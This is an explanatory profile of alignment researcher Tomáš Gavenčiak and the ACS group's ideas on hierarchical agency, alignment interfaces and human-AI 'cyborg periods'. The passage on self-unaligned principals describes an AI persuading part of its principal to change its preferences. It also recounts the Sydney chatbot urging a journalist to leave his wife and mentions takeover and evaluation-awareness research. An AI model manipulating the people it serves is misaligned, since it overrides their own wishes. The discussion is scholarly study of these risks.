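# Tomáš Gavenčiak on agents made of agents and the future of human-AI systems

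## Who Gavenčiak is and what he has written

Tomáš Gavenčiak is a computer scientist in Prague who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to. He and the physicist Jan Kulveit were the founding core of the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS), which they announced in 2022 at Charles University. He worked on graph theory, algorithms and game theory before turning to alignment, and much of his alignment work concerns situations with more than one party.

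An *agent* is a system that one can usefully describe as pursuing goals. A person is an agent, and ACS holds that a company or a social movement often is too. A *language model* is an AI system trained to predict text. With suitable instructions and tools, it can act as an agent, for instance by writing and running code. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Much alignment research is about a single powerful AGI and the developers who have to make it behave as intended. ACS began from the suspicion that this picture leaves out too much.

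Gavenčiak's public work touches on agents made of other agents, how the balance between people and AI may shift, and experiments in which language models interact. Most of it is joint work, and Kulveit in particular has written far more on these themes than Gavenčiak has, so it is important to distinguish his views from those of his co-authors.

### From pursuit games to alignment

All three of his theses at Charles University deal with the same family of games. In the basic version, a cop and a robber stand on the points of a network (a *graph*, in mathematics) and take turns moving along its links, at most one step at a time. Both can see the whole graph. The cop wins by landing on the robber's point, and the robber wins by staying free forever. In his bachelor's thesis, *Hry na grafech* ("Games on Graphs"), Gavenčiak (2007) studied the graphs on which the cop has a winning strategy. In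 his master's thesis, *Hry na grafech ve vztahu k zdvihovým parametrům grafů*, Gavenčiak (2009) gave the robber unlimited speed and worked out exactly which graphs a single cop can still win on. His main result was an algorithm that decides the fast-robber game on interval graphs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size. In an interval graph, each point stands for a stretch of a line, and two points are linked when their stretches overlap.

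Gavenčiak defended his doctoral thesis in the Department of Applied Mathematics on 2 June 2016. In *Structural and complexity questions of graph theory* (Gavenčiak, 2016), he surveyed the field and added three results. He highlights the result that fifteen cops always win on a connected string graph, which is made by drawing curves and linking every pair that cross. He also returned to the fast robber on interval graphs and extended several notions from graphs to hypergraphs, where one link can join more than two points.

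Mathematicians care about such games partly because they connect with "width parameters", measures of how a graph is built. These theorems assume that a cop makes no mistakes and has unlimited time to think, which matters more for his later work. The two theoretical papers on agents that he co-wrote in 2024 drop that assumption.

He did a postdoc in the algorithms group at ETH Zurich, and also worked at the Czech Technical University's AI centre, at Google Zurich and at CZ.NIC, the association that runs the Czech internet domain. His work extended beyond the subjects of his theses to include algorithmic game theory, computational complexity, deep learning, scheduling and algorithms for genomics. He also wrote software, including Rain, a framework for spreading computations over many machines, and GameGym, a library for game theory. He then worked as an independent alignment researcher, funded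 by EA Grants, a programme of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. At the time, he was also co-managing a Tibetan tea house in Prague, and he listed value learning (how an AI might infer what people care about) and statistical physics among his interests.

During the pandemic, Gavenčiak worked with people who would later work with him on alignment. His page on ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists a 2020 paper on how robust the estimated effects of measures against COVID-19 were. Kulveit and Gavin Leech are among its ten authors. The biography on the website of his current project, Understanding the Limitations of AI Oversight, adds a COVID paper in *Science*. Kulveit had meanwhile co-founded a project called Epidemic Forecasting, according to the profile *Jan Kulveit* by MATS, a training programme for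 alignment researchers. When ACS opened two years later, its two core members and one of its first collaborators had already published together on a subject where results depend heavily on the modeller's assumptions.

### A group half inside the university

The founding text, *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* (2022), names Kulveit and Gavenčiak as the group's core and Leech and Mihaly Barasz as its initial collaborators. The group wrote it with Leech, so it states the group's position and doesn't show which ideas began with Gavenčiak. Its research agenda starts from the claim that alignment problems arise at many boundaries at once, both between developers and their AI and between companies, states and citizens, and that solving them one at a time may fail.

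The academic half of ACS belongs to the Centre for Theoretical Study at Charles University, a small institute whose members work in fields such as statistical physics, evolutionary biology, cultural anthropology and phenomenology. The other half is a nonprofit that supports the group, giving it more flexibility and access to resources and letting it pay competitive salaries. The group described itself as fully funded at the start, and its backers included the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

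The founders of ACS had several reasons for basing it at a university. They wanted easy access to academia's enormous brainpower and knowledge, which they thought readers of LessWrong, the web forum where much alignment research appears, sometimes undervalue. They considered parts of academic culture and its incentives dysfunctional but other parts very good, and expected that "our critics will help us follow good norms". They also hoped it would help them recruit, since someone who wants an academic career gives up less by joining a university group than by working independently or at an unusual think tank, and ACS could supervise master's and doctoral dissertations.

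Writing for himself in a comment on an effective altruism forum, Gavenčiak was less optimistic about what academia will do for alignment. He thought an estimate of academic research's contribution was too generous about academia's ability to solve the core problems. He proposed separating work on the problem itself from work that improves the wider field, through better fundamental models, tools and practices, or by making the field easier to learn. In his view, a strong field helps with every adjacent problem, but only up to a point. As the field grows, it branches into more directions, and progress slows in those that are not its focus. With enough money it would eventually solve any problem, but with increasing waste. He concluded that past work in AI had helped alignment a good deal, but that future work would help less and less unless alignment became a focus of the field or came close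 to one. On where to put research effort, he expected returns to general academia "to diminish much faster than to EA safety research".

He offered this as an intuition and a sketch of a model, without data, and said he did not know how to model a field's focal points or how likely alignment was to end up near one. The comment conflicts with ACS less than it first appears to, because it is about researchers who happen to work near alignment while aiming at something else. ACS is a dedicated group that draws colleagues, students and critics from a university, and it has an associated nonprofit for whatever the university does badly. His "unless" also matters, because the large machine-learning conferences now accept papers on how AI should fit into society, including one of his.

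### ACS now, and his place in it

The group's agenda was mostly conceptual in 2022, but by late 2025 its experimental side had clearly grown. In *ACS is hiring*, Kulveit (2025) advertised three kinds of post, with one- to two-year contracts in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area. The first was for research on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI replaces people step by step, without a sudden takeover. The second was for research on the "psychology and sociology" of language models, such as whether they can introspect, how they behave in groups and how ideologies spread between them. The third was for turning ideas about AI psychology and the foundations of agency into machine-learning experiments.

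Kulveit describes a small team of polymaths who travel a lot and are free to join one another's projects. He writes that the group does not focus on academic publishing but does enough of it for its researchers to keep university jobs as a fallback, which is a more relaxed version of the 2022 recruiting argument.

In 2024, Gavenčiak's page on the code-hosting site GitHub (gavento) described him as a researcher at ACS working on alignment theory, game theory and "complex LLM agent interactions" (LLM stands for large language model). In October 2025, the university's directory for the Centre for Theoretical Study listed both him and Kulveit. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, gives his affiliation as ACS. This is the most recent evidence that he is still there, but an affiliation line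 reflects the time of writing, so it is better evidence for early 2026 than for the end of the year.

His most visible work in 2026 is part of a different project, though. With Vojta Kovařík, a game theorist at the Czech Technical University and Charles University, he studies the limits of overseeing AI by observing its behaviour, either in tests before release or through monitoring afterwards. Effective Ventures, a charity in the effective altruism movement, funds the project. His biography on Understanding the Limitations of AI Oversight lists his doctorate, Zurich, the COVID work and "many years" of research in AI and AI safety, but not ACS. It is only three lines long, so the omission doesn't show that he has left. Most likely he has kept the affiliation while putting much of his effort elsewhere.

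### The summer school

According to the same biography, he has organised the Human-Aligned AI Summer School, a four-day course on alignment in Prague. The fourth edition ran on 17–20 July 2024. The fifth was on 22–25 July 2025, according to *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* (2025), and *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* (2026) set the sixth for 13–16 July. Both calls for applications appear on his LessWrong profile and on Kovařík's (VojtaKovarik), so they are joint posts. In June 2025 Gavenčiak also posted an appeal for more participants, especially people new to alignment with a strong background in machine learning, mathematics or computer science, and said there was some money to support them.

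The school takes doctoral students, researchers from inside and outside academia, and other talented students. Lectures and single-topic series alternate with small workshops, panels and informal discussion. The school focuses more on approaches and frameworks than on the latest results. Most of the content is technical, and in 2026 the organisers assumed that participants understood current machine-learning methods.

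ACS's themes are one part of the programme among several. In 2024, one of six topics was what an AI should be aligned *to* when many stakeholders and many AI systems interact. In 2026, one of five was "complex systems alignment", under which the organisers asked how to align a whole civilisation after AGI. The other four topics that year were the classical arguments for AI risk, the later stages of training, ways of understanding current AIs, and whether capable systems converge on similar internal representations.

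His link to PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into alignment, is much weaker. In his post on InterLab, a toolkit for experiments with interacting language models, he mentions PIBBSS as a place where people could do projects. Neither his LessWrong profile nor his 2026 biography lists any role there.

### What he has written on alignment

On LessWrong Gavenčiak calls himself "A researcher in CS theory, AI safety and other stuff." The small body of alignment writing that can most safely be treated as his own voice consists of the long InterLab post and a number of forum comments. The most substantial comment is about how to divide a budget between human and AI labour. Another is the argument about academia. In a third, he objected to an essay that used children's play as a metaphor for the race to build AGI. He replied that playfulness and the love of a challenge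 don't drive the companies, and that if the engineers lost those motives but kept the prestige and career prospects, the industry "would probably merely slow down a bit". On a different subject, he argued at length on the effective altruism forum about quantum randomness and the chances of human extinction.

His co-authored work is larger and more technical. Two workshop papers from 2024, both co-authored with Kulveit, deal with boundedly rational agents, which have limited capacity to work out the best action. "Path Divergence Objective", on which he was first author, covers how such an agent makes decisions when it sees only part of its environment. "Free-Energy Equilibria", on which ML Anthology lists him second of eight authors, covers what happens when several such agents interact. In the 2026 ICML paper, he, Kulveit, Leech and Raymond Douglas argue that researchers should test how well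 people and AI perform together instead of only pitting one against the other. Five posts from June and July 2026, including "Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness" and "If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?", belong to the oversight project with Kovařík.

His profile also lists the 2025 edition of a "shallow review" of technical AI safety, which is another joint work, and two 2025 posts on how a language model's beliefs change as it reasons step by step in writing. The profile does not separate solo posts from shared ones, so a piece listed there may have co-authors.

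Gavenčiak signed the 2022 ACS announcement, a group work, as one of two core members. It contains the ideas people most readily associate with him, above all the idea of agents made of other agents. Kulveit wrote most of the longer work in which those ideas developed.

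## Agents made of agents: the case for a theory and the objections

A company can try to enter a new market while its employees mostly want shorter hours. ACS treats both the company and its employees as agents, and neither description replaces the other. The group calls the company a *superagent* and the employees *subagents*, and uses *hierarchical agency* for the study of how they shape each other. In 2024 Kulveit named Gavenčiak as one of his four collaborators at ACS, but Gavenčiak's own public contributions to this debate are short comments.

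### A theory for the vertical direction

Game theory describes agents on the same level, such as two firms or two states, and gives exact meanings to words like "threat" and "defection". In *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, ACS calls this tradition "horizontal game theory" and argues that no similarly good theory exists for a superagent and the agents that make it up. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Kulveit likens current knowledge about superagents to knowledge about conflict before John von Neumann and Thomas Schelling. Knowledge about conflict was then scattered across military handbooks, gambling theory and ethical treatises, and he suspects most people doubted that mathematics could help.

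Cults are hard to describe formally. A cult gains power by making its followers less independent, but the followers approve of what they are doing. Their utility functions (numerical scores for how much an agent wants each outcome) now match the cult's, so a standard model would show perfect harmony. The model has no term for the agency they have lost. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit contrasted the cult with a well-functioning family, whose members can do more because they belong to it. He added that members can also weaken the superagent until it falls apart.

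ACS's other example is a team in conflict with its company. Both are superagents relative to the individual employee, and they fight partly over her loyalty. Ordinary game theory could treat the team and the company as two players, but it would then treat the employee only as a prize, although she is also an agent and part of both players.

Social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision, covers only the upward direction. It cannot easily express what it means for a corporation to want more loyal employees. A vote also typically produces something like a contract rather than another voter, so one cannot apply the theory again with the result as a member of a larger group. Market models do better because traders and prices affect each other. But traders in such a model can only bid and trade, and Kulveit told Filan that allowing even a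 few deals outside the market changes the dynamics. He also worried that the market would squeeze out the less capable parts. Filan pointed to a model that avoids this by giving every bidder an allowance, so even an unlucky bidder eventually gets another try.

Kulveit wants a formalism in which superagents and subagents are the same type of object, so that the theory is *scale-free* and works at whichever level one starts. It has to represent goals or beliefs and allow for real conflicts between levels. He credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with a good attempt. Garrabrant's framework, described in *Cartesian Frames* (2021), has operations that merge several agents into a superagent, whose options can differ from those of its members. Kulveit objects that the framework's objects have no goals, so nobody can use it to write "The cult wants its members to be more cultish."

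These examples make a good case that something is missing, though "nothing similarly good" may be too strong. One commenter on the announcement noted that organisational economics already has much game theory about firms and their managers, employees and contractors. The commenter added that the field remains unsolved, perhaps because the phenomena are complex, which should lower hopes for a simple theory.

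### Alignment interfaces

ACS calls each boundary between two systems with different goals an *alignment interface*. A typical plan is to align the first powerful AGI with its creators and assume that the AGI will then solve problems such as politics. This plan deals with only one interface, which is reasonable if the problems at different interfaces are independent or nearly so. ACS gives substantial weight to the possibility that they interact strongly.

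Suppose a developer builds a narrow AI that is very good at modelling and persuading people. It might do exactly what the developer asks, causing no trouble at that interface, and still upset relations between governments and citizens or between rival states. ACS also expects proposals for AI that doesn't lie to affect several interfaces. These cases make it plausible that the interfaces interact, but they don't show how strongly, and the group presents the idea as a bet.

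### When the principal disagrees with itself

Even aligning one AI with one person can be difficult, because the *principal*, the person or group the AI is meant to be aligned with, may be *self-unaligned*, with parts that want conflicting things. In ACS's toy model, a system H has parts p_i with different wants, a shared picture of the world, and a rule Σ that combines the wants into a choice. An alignment procedure takes H and, if it succeeds, returns an AI aligned with H.

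As an illustration, let H have three parts that value three options as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| p₂ | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| p₃ | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Sum | 16 | 17 | 14 |

Let Σ be majority voting. A beats B with the votes of p₁ and p₃, B beats C with those of p₁ and p₂, and C beats A with those of p₂ and p₃, so the majority preferences form a cycle. If H votes on A against B and then on the winner against C, it chooses C. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with A against C leads to B, so whoever sets the order decides the result. Adding up the values instead ranks B first and C last. An AI that follows H's voting procedure and an AI that maximises H's total value will therefore do different things, and a developer could describe either as aligned with H.

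Adding the values assumes that a point on p₁'s scale is worth the same as a point on p₃'s. Doubling p₃'s numbers leaves its preferences unchanged but makes the sums 21, 18 and 24, so C wins. "Aligned with H" has no definite meaning here until someone chooses Σ and, if Σ adds values, a common scale. The toy model also simplifies the problem by assuming that its parts agree on the facts and differ only in what they want.

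ACS also worries that an AI might find it easier to change H than to serve it. Suppose the AI persuades p₃ to swap the scores it gives A and B, so that A now gets 1 point and B gets 5. B's total rises from 17 to 21, and B now beats both rivals in a vote, so the circle is gone and voting and adding agree. The AI has done well by either measure, but it did so by changing a part of H that never asked to change. ACS thinks that under some definitions of alignment, an apparently successful AI would have an ongoing reason to do this, and that putting people under such pressure could be dangerous.

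Kulveit's real-world example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that told a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. Most people saw this as plain misalignment. Kulveit did not dispute that, but he told Filan that the chatbot also gave the journalist the juicy interview he presumably wanted, and that Microsoft had told it to be engaging. This interpretation reveals little about what happened inside the model, since almost any output could be matched to somebody's wish. But that is the problem Kulveit has in mind, because an AI that receives fifteen conflicting desires and no rule for resolving them will be aligned with something whatever it does.

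Yudkowsky had long before proposed an answer called *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Kulveit objects that nobody has written down the equations. He hopes a theory of hierarchical agency will make it possible to specify a fair process by which values change, or even what it would mean for a superagent to be kind to its parts.

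### Yudkowsky's objection and two replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, responded to the ACS announcement with a long and hostile comment. He called the interface between developers and one AI "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal" than every other, and different in kind. He gave the example of a lab employee who might sell the code to China, which he thought would be a terrible security problem, but one that takes none of the skills needed to build an AGI that doesn't destroy the world. He thought it unrealistic to expect major governments to help. He also suspected that people move to easier problems because nobody knows how to make progress on the technical one, and then draw a diagram that makes them look related. He allowed that governance work could still do some good if the people doing it were frank about this.

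Kulveit replied that they differed over continuity. He thought Yudkowsky imagined a sharp line between AIs too weak to help with alignment and AIs strong enough to kill everyone. Kulveit expected mostly gradual change, in which the most powerful AI remains much weaker than the rest of the world combined and the rest of the world resists a takeover. Politics would become strange well before the decisive period, and people would have to align a whole ecosystem of AIs. He granted that Yudkowsky's way of thinking is good for noticing problems, and that he would be much more pessimistic about his own work if he shared it.

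One commenter objected that "continuity" bundled separate assumptions, among them that AI will advance slowly and that some AIs will be weak enough to be safe yet strong enough to help. Another, who had reacted much as Yudkowsky did, did not think the disagreement was about continuity. The second commenter has a point. If Kulveit is right about gradual change, many interfaces will matter at once, which answers the objection that only one of them counts. But the interfaces may still have nothing technical in common, and only a working theory that applied to several of them would show that they do.

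Gavenčiak took a different line in a comment that appears without a name in some copies of the thread but is listed on his profile page. He denied that the idea of interfaces points mainly to governance research, though he conceded that the group's diagram might mislead people on this. He thought interfaces raise the question of what it means to align a complex system when one is aligning only part of it and the system may not be aligned with itself. He said this enlarges "the space of meanings of 'success'" as well as the space of solutions. As an example of a way to "win-lose", he described a future in which people endorse every step and their preferences survive and spread, but in a form they would find repugnant today.

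Gavenčiak criticized studying developers and one AI in isolation, arguing that nobody really knows what the goal of alignment is. He said researchers work with an informal and rather simple notion of it, which one could caricature as "not losing right away". He accepted that a broader picture may seem only to add a second problem to the first, but he thought it also offers new views of what people actually want, in which winning and losing have degrees and several dimensions.

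This doesn't affect Yudkowsky's ranking of the dangers. If the first AGI kills everyone, the question of partial success won't arise. Gavenčiak's point is about the target of alignment, and it also applies to Yudkowsky's preferred interface, because developers are as self-unaligned as anyone else. It doesn't rely on gradual progress, so it holds even if Kulveit is wrong about continuity.

### Reasoners that could not exist

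In another comment, Gavenčiak questioned conclusions drawn from idealised agents. The best-known is AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent. It predicts by Solomonoff's method, which considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. It then picks the action with the best expected result. Gavenčiak noted that the universe seems to be bounded in time and space, so running anything like this may be impossible for any non-trivial model. He wrote that this "significantly weakens or changes some of the implications".

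He backed this with a rough upper bound. It assumes that each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe tests one program per Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, for about 10¹¹⁰ years. That allows about 2⁸⁰⁰ programs. (He also wrote the figure as 10²⁵⁰, although 2⁸⁰⁰ is nearer 10²⁴¹.) There are about that many programs 800 bits long, so the search could cover only programs up to about a hundred typed characters long.

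The bound applies to direct search, and a cleverer approximation might get much further. It gives people a reason to check whether what they have inferred from AIXI depends on unlimited computation, though it does not refute all of those inferences. Conclusions about agents made of agents may also depend on how much computation is available. Kulveit told Filan that the balance between a person's parts may depend on how limited each part is, and suggested studying this with board games, by making the players stronger and seeing whether the value of a position changes. Similarly, a settlement among the parts of H could break down once an AI makes some of them cleverer.

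### Objections to the frame itself

A commenter on *Hierarchical Agency* asked whether the key question was still how to align the agent at the top. Kulveit replied that "top" in his sense has nothing to do with power. A university's Tea Appreciation Society, for example, is a superagent to its members but has little power. He also expected the first AGI to be a composite in roughly the way a human mind is, in which case there may be no separate agent at the top to align.

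The commenter then disputed the premise, arguing that modeling the mind as several agents isn't very useful and is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that the components of early AGIs won't be much like agents either. Kulveit's reply about the tea society clears up a misunderstanding but doesn't settle this objection. His test for agency, which he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is whether describing a thing by its beliefs and desires helps to predict it. By that test, whether the parts of an AI are agents is an empirical question.

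The same commenter worried that alignment researchers rely too heavily on mathematics. Kulveit replied that developers can train a model to minimise a precisely defined distance between two probability distributions, or they can tell it in English to make what it reads "less surprising". The English version works under light training, but under heavy training he expects the model's notion of "surprising" to drift into something its developers would not recognise. He fears the same for words such as "honesty". Another commenter doubted that any theory could be scale-free, since in physics the rules that hold for small parts often fail for the whole.

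Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, shares the aim but prefers "coalitional" to "hierarchical". A theory with three layers doing three different jobs would be hierarchical without being scale-free, he argues, whereas coalitions divide naturally into smaller coalitions. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), he treats an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests and bargain over how the whole agent develops. Even a "dumb" subagent can keep influence it secured early, as childhood goals still steer an adult. He calls these ideas speculative and vague.

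Kulveit's requirements rule out Ngo's three-layer theory because they call for the same type of object at every level. In a reply under Kulveit's post, someone, probably Kulveit himself, wrote that it is unclear whether "hierarchical agency" is the right name. Still, the choice of word matters a little, because "coalition" suggests members who bargained over joining and could hold out for better terms. That fits the parts of a reasonably healthy mind but describes a cult poorly.

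### Formal results by late 2026

In May 2024, Kulveit told Filan that ACS was trying to invent the formalism, but said "I would not claim we are there yet". Other researchers have since made progress on two parts of the problem: when a group counts as one agent, and when its members gain from belonging to it.

A reviewer of *Hierarchical Agency*, who was not fully convinced by the hierarchical frame, sketched a small model in which an agent can have intent if some belief and some utility function would make its decision the single best one. Two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. If both toss, each player can have intent, since tossing is best for a player who expects the opponent to exploit any fixed choice. But the pair cannot have intent, because two tosses make four outcomes equally likely, and some fixed pair of choices would serve any utility function at least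 as well. If both choose heads, the players and the pair can all have intent.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, treat the question more generally. They count a group as a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour, which is close to Kulveit's test. Their simplest case is a common design in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. One component, the critic, learns to predict the reward accurately, and another, the actor, picks actions that the critic rates highly. Neither maximises the reward itself, but the combined system behaves as if it did, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the simpler one-agent description is a valid summary of the two-part one. They also use the method to measure how far different voting rules turn a set of voters into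 a single agent, which gives a way to compare choices of Σ.

Kulveit himself places his hopes in active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent predicts what it will sense and then reduces its errors by revising the prediction or acting to make it come true. It appeals to him because it expresses beliefs and goals in the same terms. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) gives conditions under which several such agents together form a larger one. Their exchanges with each other become internal to the larger agent, and only their contacts with the outside world remain at its boundary. If a firm were such an agent, emails between colleagues would be part of its thinking and emails to customers part of its behaviour. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) applies a similar idea to a school of fish, modelled as one agent that estimates in which direction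 the water gets darker. It is still a hypothesis that the school's movements actually carry out this inference.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025), which appeared at ICML in 2026, gives the fullest mathematical treatment of how members fare. It represents an agent as a probability distribution P_i over outcomes, where a high probability means that the agent both expects and favours the outcome. The value of outcome o to agent i is log P_i(o), because training a language model amounts to maximising log-probability. Agents are combined by *logarithmic pooling*, which raises each agent's probability for an outcome to the power of that agent's weight, multiplies the results and rescales them to add up to one across outcomes. An agent gains from membership if its expected value is higher under the pooled distribution than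 under its own.

A small example shows how everyone can gain. Two friends each give dinner a probability of 0.80. One gives a concert 0.19 and football 0.01, and the other gives the concert 0.01 and football 0.19. Pooling with equal weights raises dinner to about 0.90 and gives the other two about 0.05 each. Each friend's expected value rises from −0.540 to −0.509, because pooling favours the option they both like and gives little probability to options that either of them strongly dislikes. Plain averaging would leave dinner at 0.80, give the others 0.10 each and lower both friends' expected value to about −0.805.

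Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make some members better off without making others worse off, and that logarithmic pooling can't either when there are only two possible outcomes. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone, but for some sets of agents, no choice of weights achieves this.

They also prove that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. A company might profit from a merger that ruins one of its departments, so knowing that an arrangement benefits the agents at one level is little help in judging whether it benefits those below. Another theorem covers strengthening a benevolent part of a model while holding the model's overall behaviour nearly fixed. If the increase is large enough relative to the change allowed, some opposing part must also gain weight. This result depends heavily on the restriction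 on overall behaviour, and training that lets the whole model change need not have the same effect.

The framework meets Kulveit's first requirement, since pooling agents yields another agent of the same type, but it falls short on expressiveness. "Gaining" means only that the pool puts more weight on outcomes the agent already favoured, and the weights come from outside the model. Lee and colleagues also show that one can split any agent this way into any number of distinct subagents, so the mathematics does not determine which parts are really there. Agents in the framework also have no goals about other agents unless the outcomes include those agents' states, so the cult that wants more devoted followers remains difficult to express.

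## How the balance between humans and AI may shift

Gavenčiak has written about how people and AI may come to divide work mainly in two comments under *Cyborg Periods* (2023), an ACS post. Most of the post's ideas came from Kulveit and his private discussions with a few others, and a colleague named Rose wrote most of it. Kulveit and Rose expected several AI transitions, at different times in different fields, each with up to three periods.

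In the *human period*, people clearly outperform AI, and AI helps them only a little, if at all. In the *cyborg period*, the two have different strengths, so teams of humans and AI do better than either alone. In the *AI period*, human help adds almost nothing to what AI can do alone, or even makes the results worse. In early 2023 Kulveit and Rose put alignment research and high-level organisational decisions in the human period; visual art, programming and trading in the cyborg period; and chess and go in the AI period. They thought some fields might jump straight to the AI period and others might never reach it.

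They also thought the order of the transitions could determine the outcome. If AI improves human coordination before it speeds up AI research, people might use narrow systems to bargain over how much power to give AI. If culture and AI research change first, an ideology that treats handing power to AI as virtuous might spread. Even a short cyborg period could be pivotal, because human-AI teams would be more powerful than people alone, and people would still influence what the teams did.

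### Splitting a budget

Readers of the post disagreed about how much a human adds to a chess engine. One pointed out that a person with an engine can't be weaker than the engine, since the person can always play the move it suggests. Someone replied that this makes the human's part negligible, and guessed that a million dollars of extra computing power would improve a team's play more than its human expert does.

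In his first comment, Gavenčiak turns this kind of comparison into a general test. He asks what split of a $1000 project budget between human labour and AI would give the best result. In the human period, all of it goes to people, as in making a physical sculpture. In the AI period, all of it goes to AI, and moving even one dollar to people makes the result worse, because the project loses some capacity or because human input adds noise. In the cyborg period, both get a share, and neither share would drop to zero even if prices changed about tenfold. This price condition excludes cases like a firm that keeps human proofreaders only because AI is slightly too expensive.

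He said the definition was still not well formalised. Artists and philosophers already use weak AI somewhere in their business, so someone has to draw an artificial line around the core of the work. He added that people remain very valuable to a well-aligned AI as a source of preferences and feedback, and he did not know whether this belongs to the cyborg period or the AI period. If expressing a preference counts as labour, a field with well-aligned AI might never leave the cyborg period, even if people do no other work in it.

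In his second comment, Gavenčiak suggested that transitions in complex, real-world fields may be less sharp than in chess. A chess engine plays the whole game, but an advertising agency does many different jobs, and AI can take over some of them years before others. He proposed tracking the ratio of resources spent on AI to resources spent on people in each field over time. He expected the details to differ between fields but thought the fields might share some dynamics.

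He gave three examples of questions that he thought researchers could already answer:

- **Trading:** what share of costs in quantitative trading goes to expert analysts, and what share to AI tools? He would include the cost of developing the tools but perhaps leave out basic machine-learning analytics.
- **Coding:** what share goes to AI assistants? He would leave out automated integration and testing, which belong to an earlier wave of automation.
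- **Advertising and public relations:** what share goes to AI, including AI for influencing voters? He might also count the experts who operate the AI, if the agency would not otherwise employ them.

These accounting choices can change the answer enough that two researchers studying the same agency could disagree about which period it was in. An AI operator's salary is a payment to a person, but Gavenčiak might count it as spending on AI in the advertising example.

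### When human advice makes the AI worse

Gavenčiak also explained how adding a person to a strong AI could weaken it. He thought more thinking was sure to do no harm only in a very idealised case, where the system can ignore whatever isn't useful. If the human's advice is much worse than the AI's in, say, 99.9% of cases, the system benefits from the remaining 0.1% only if it can tell which cases those are.

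He took the numbers no further, but a made-up example shows how demanding this is. Suppose a human and an AI disagree on 100,000 decisions, and the human is right in 100 of them and the AI in the other 99,900. A filter decides when to defer to the human, and it catches 90% of the cases where the human is right, which corrects 90 of the AI's mistakes. If every decision matters equally, the filter helps only if it wrongly defers to the human in fewer than 90 of the other 99,900 cases, or about 0.09%. If it wrongly deferred in 1% of them, it would add 999 mistakes, and the team would make 909 more mistakes than the AI alone.

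The limit on the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the stakes. Let *p* be the share of decisions in which the human is right, *r* the share of those that the filter catches, and *v* the benefit of a caught error relative to the harm of a wrong override. Deferring is worthwhile if the false-alarm rate stays below *v* × *r* × *p* / (1 − *p*). If the benefit is 100 times the harm, the limit rises to about 9%, and the filter with a 1% false-alarm rate is well worth using.

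So the case for keeping a person involved is strongest where the AI's rare mistakes are disastrous and a needless override does little harm, perhaps only causing a delay. It is weak in chess, where an override can as easily lose a game as save it. The person's time also costs money. If the expense of handling each flagged case counts as a tenth of the harm from a wrong override, the limit with equal stakes falls from 0.09% to about 0.07%.

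### Testing the cost share on GitHub's rewrite

GitHub's 2026 rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot coding agent is a good test of Gavenčiak's cost-share proposal, because the company reported its AI spending. Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, led the move from the programming language TypeScript to Rust. The project produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that, by Toub's own accounting, the work took about $120,000 in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, and roughly three weeks of his time. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

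AI's share of the cost depends on what the human work cost. If Toub's time costs $10,000 a week, his three weeks come to $30,000 and AI's share is 80%. But his teammates also reviewed the work and built the bindings through which other software uses the new program, as Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. If they spent 20 person-weeks on this at $5,000 a week, AI's share drops to 48%. The salaries and the teammates' hours are guesses, and the headline figures of one engineer and $120,000 include neither.

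The teammates' hours on the rewrite would be hard to separate out even with good records. Toub, quoted in Downie's *Making the migration affordable* (2026), says the rest of the team kept greatly expanding the software during the rewrite, so presumably some of their reviewing was for that work and some for the rewrite. The estimate of what the job would once have taken also doesn't include a team size, so it isn't a reliable basis for calculating the savings.

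By the budget test, this project was in the cyborg period. Coding agents wrote most of the new program, but GitHub still needed someone to direct them and people to review the results, and it would probably have paid for some of that human work at ten times the price. The project doesn't show where programming as a whole stands, though, because it was a rewrite, and someone designing a new product has no old program or tests to work from. Engineer's Codex points out that rewrites suit agents unusually well because the old program acts as a specification, although agents tend to miss its hidden behaviour. Willison (2026) makes a similar point about the rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, where existing tests could check the new version.

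The cost share also depends on the price of tokens, a problem that more complete figures wouldn't fix. If that price fell to a tenth and GitHub repeated the same project, AI's share would fall from 48% to about 8%, using the guessed human costs of $130,000, even though the agents would do as much of the work as before. A falling share could therefore mean that people are becoming more important or just that AI is getting cheaper. Researchers who track spending need to track prices too, and ideally who does which tasks.

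### Ecosystems of AI and gradual disempowerment

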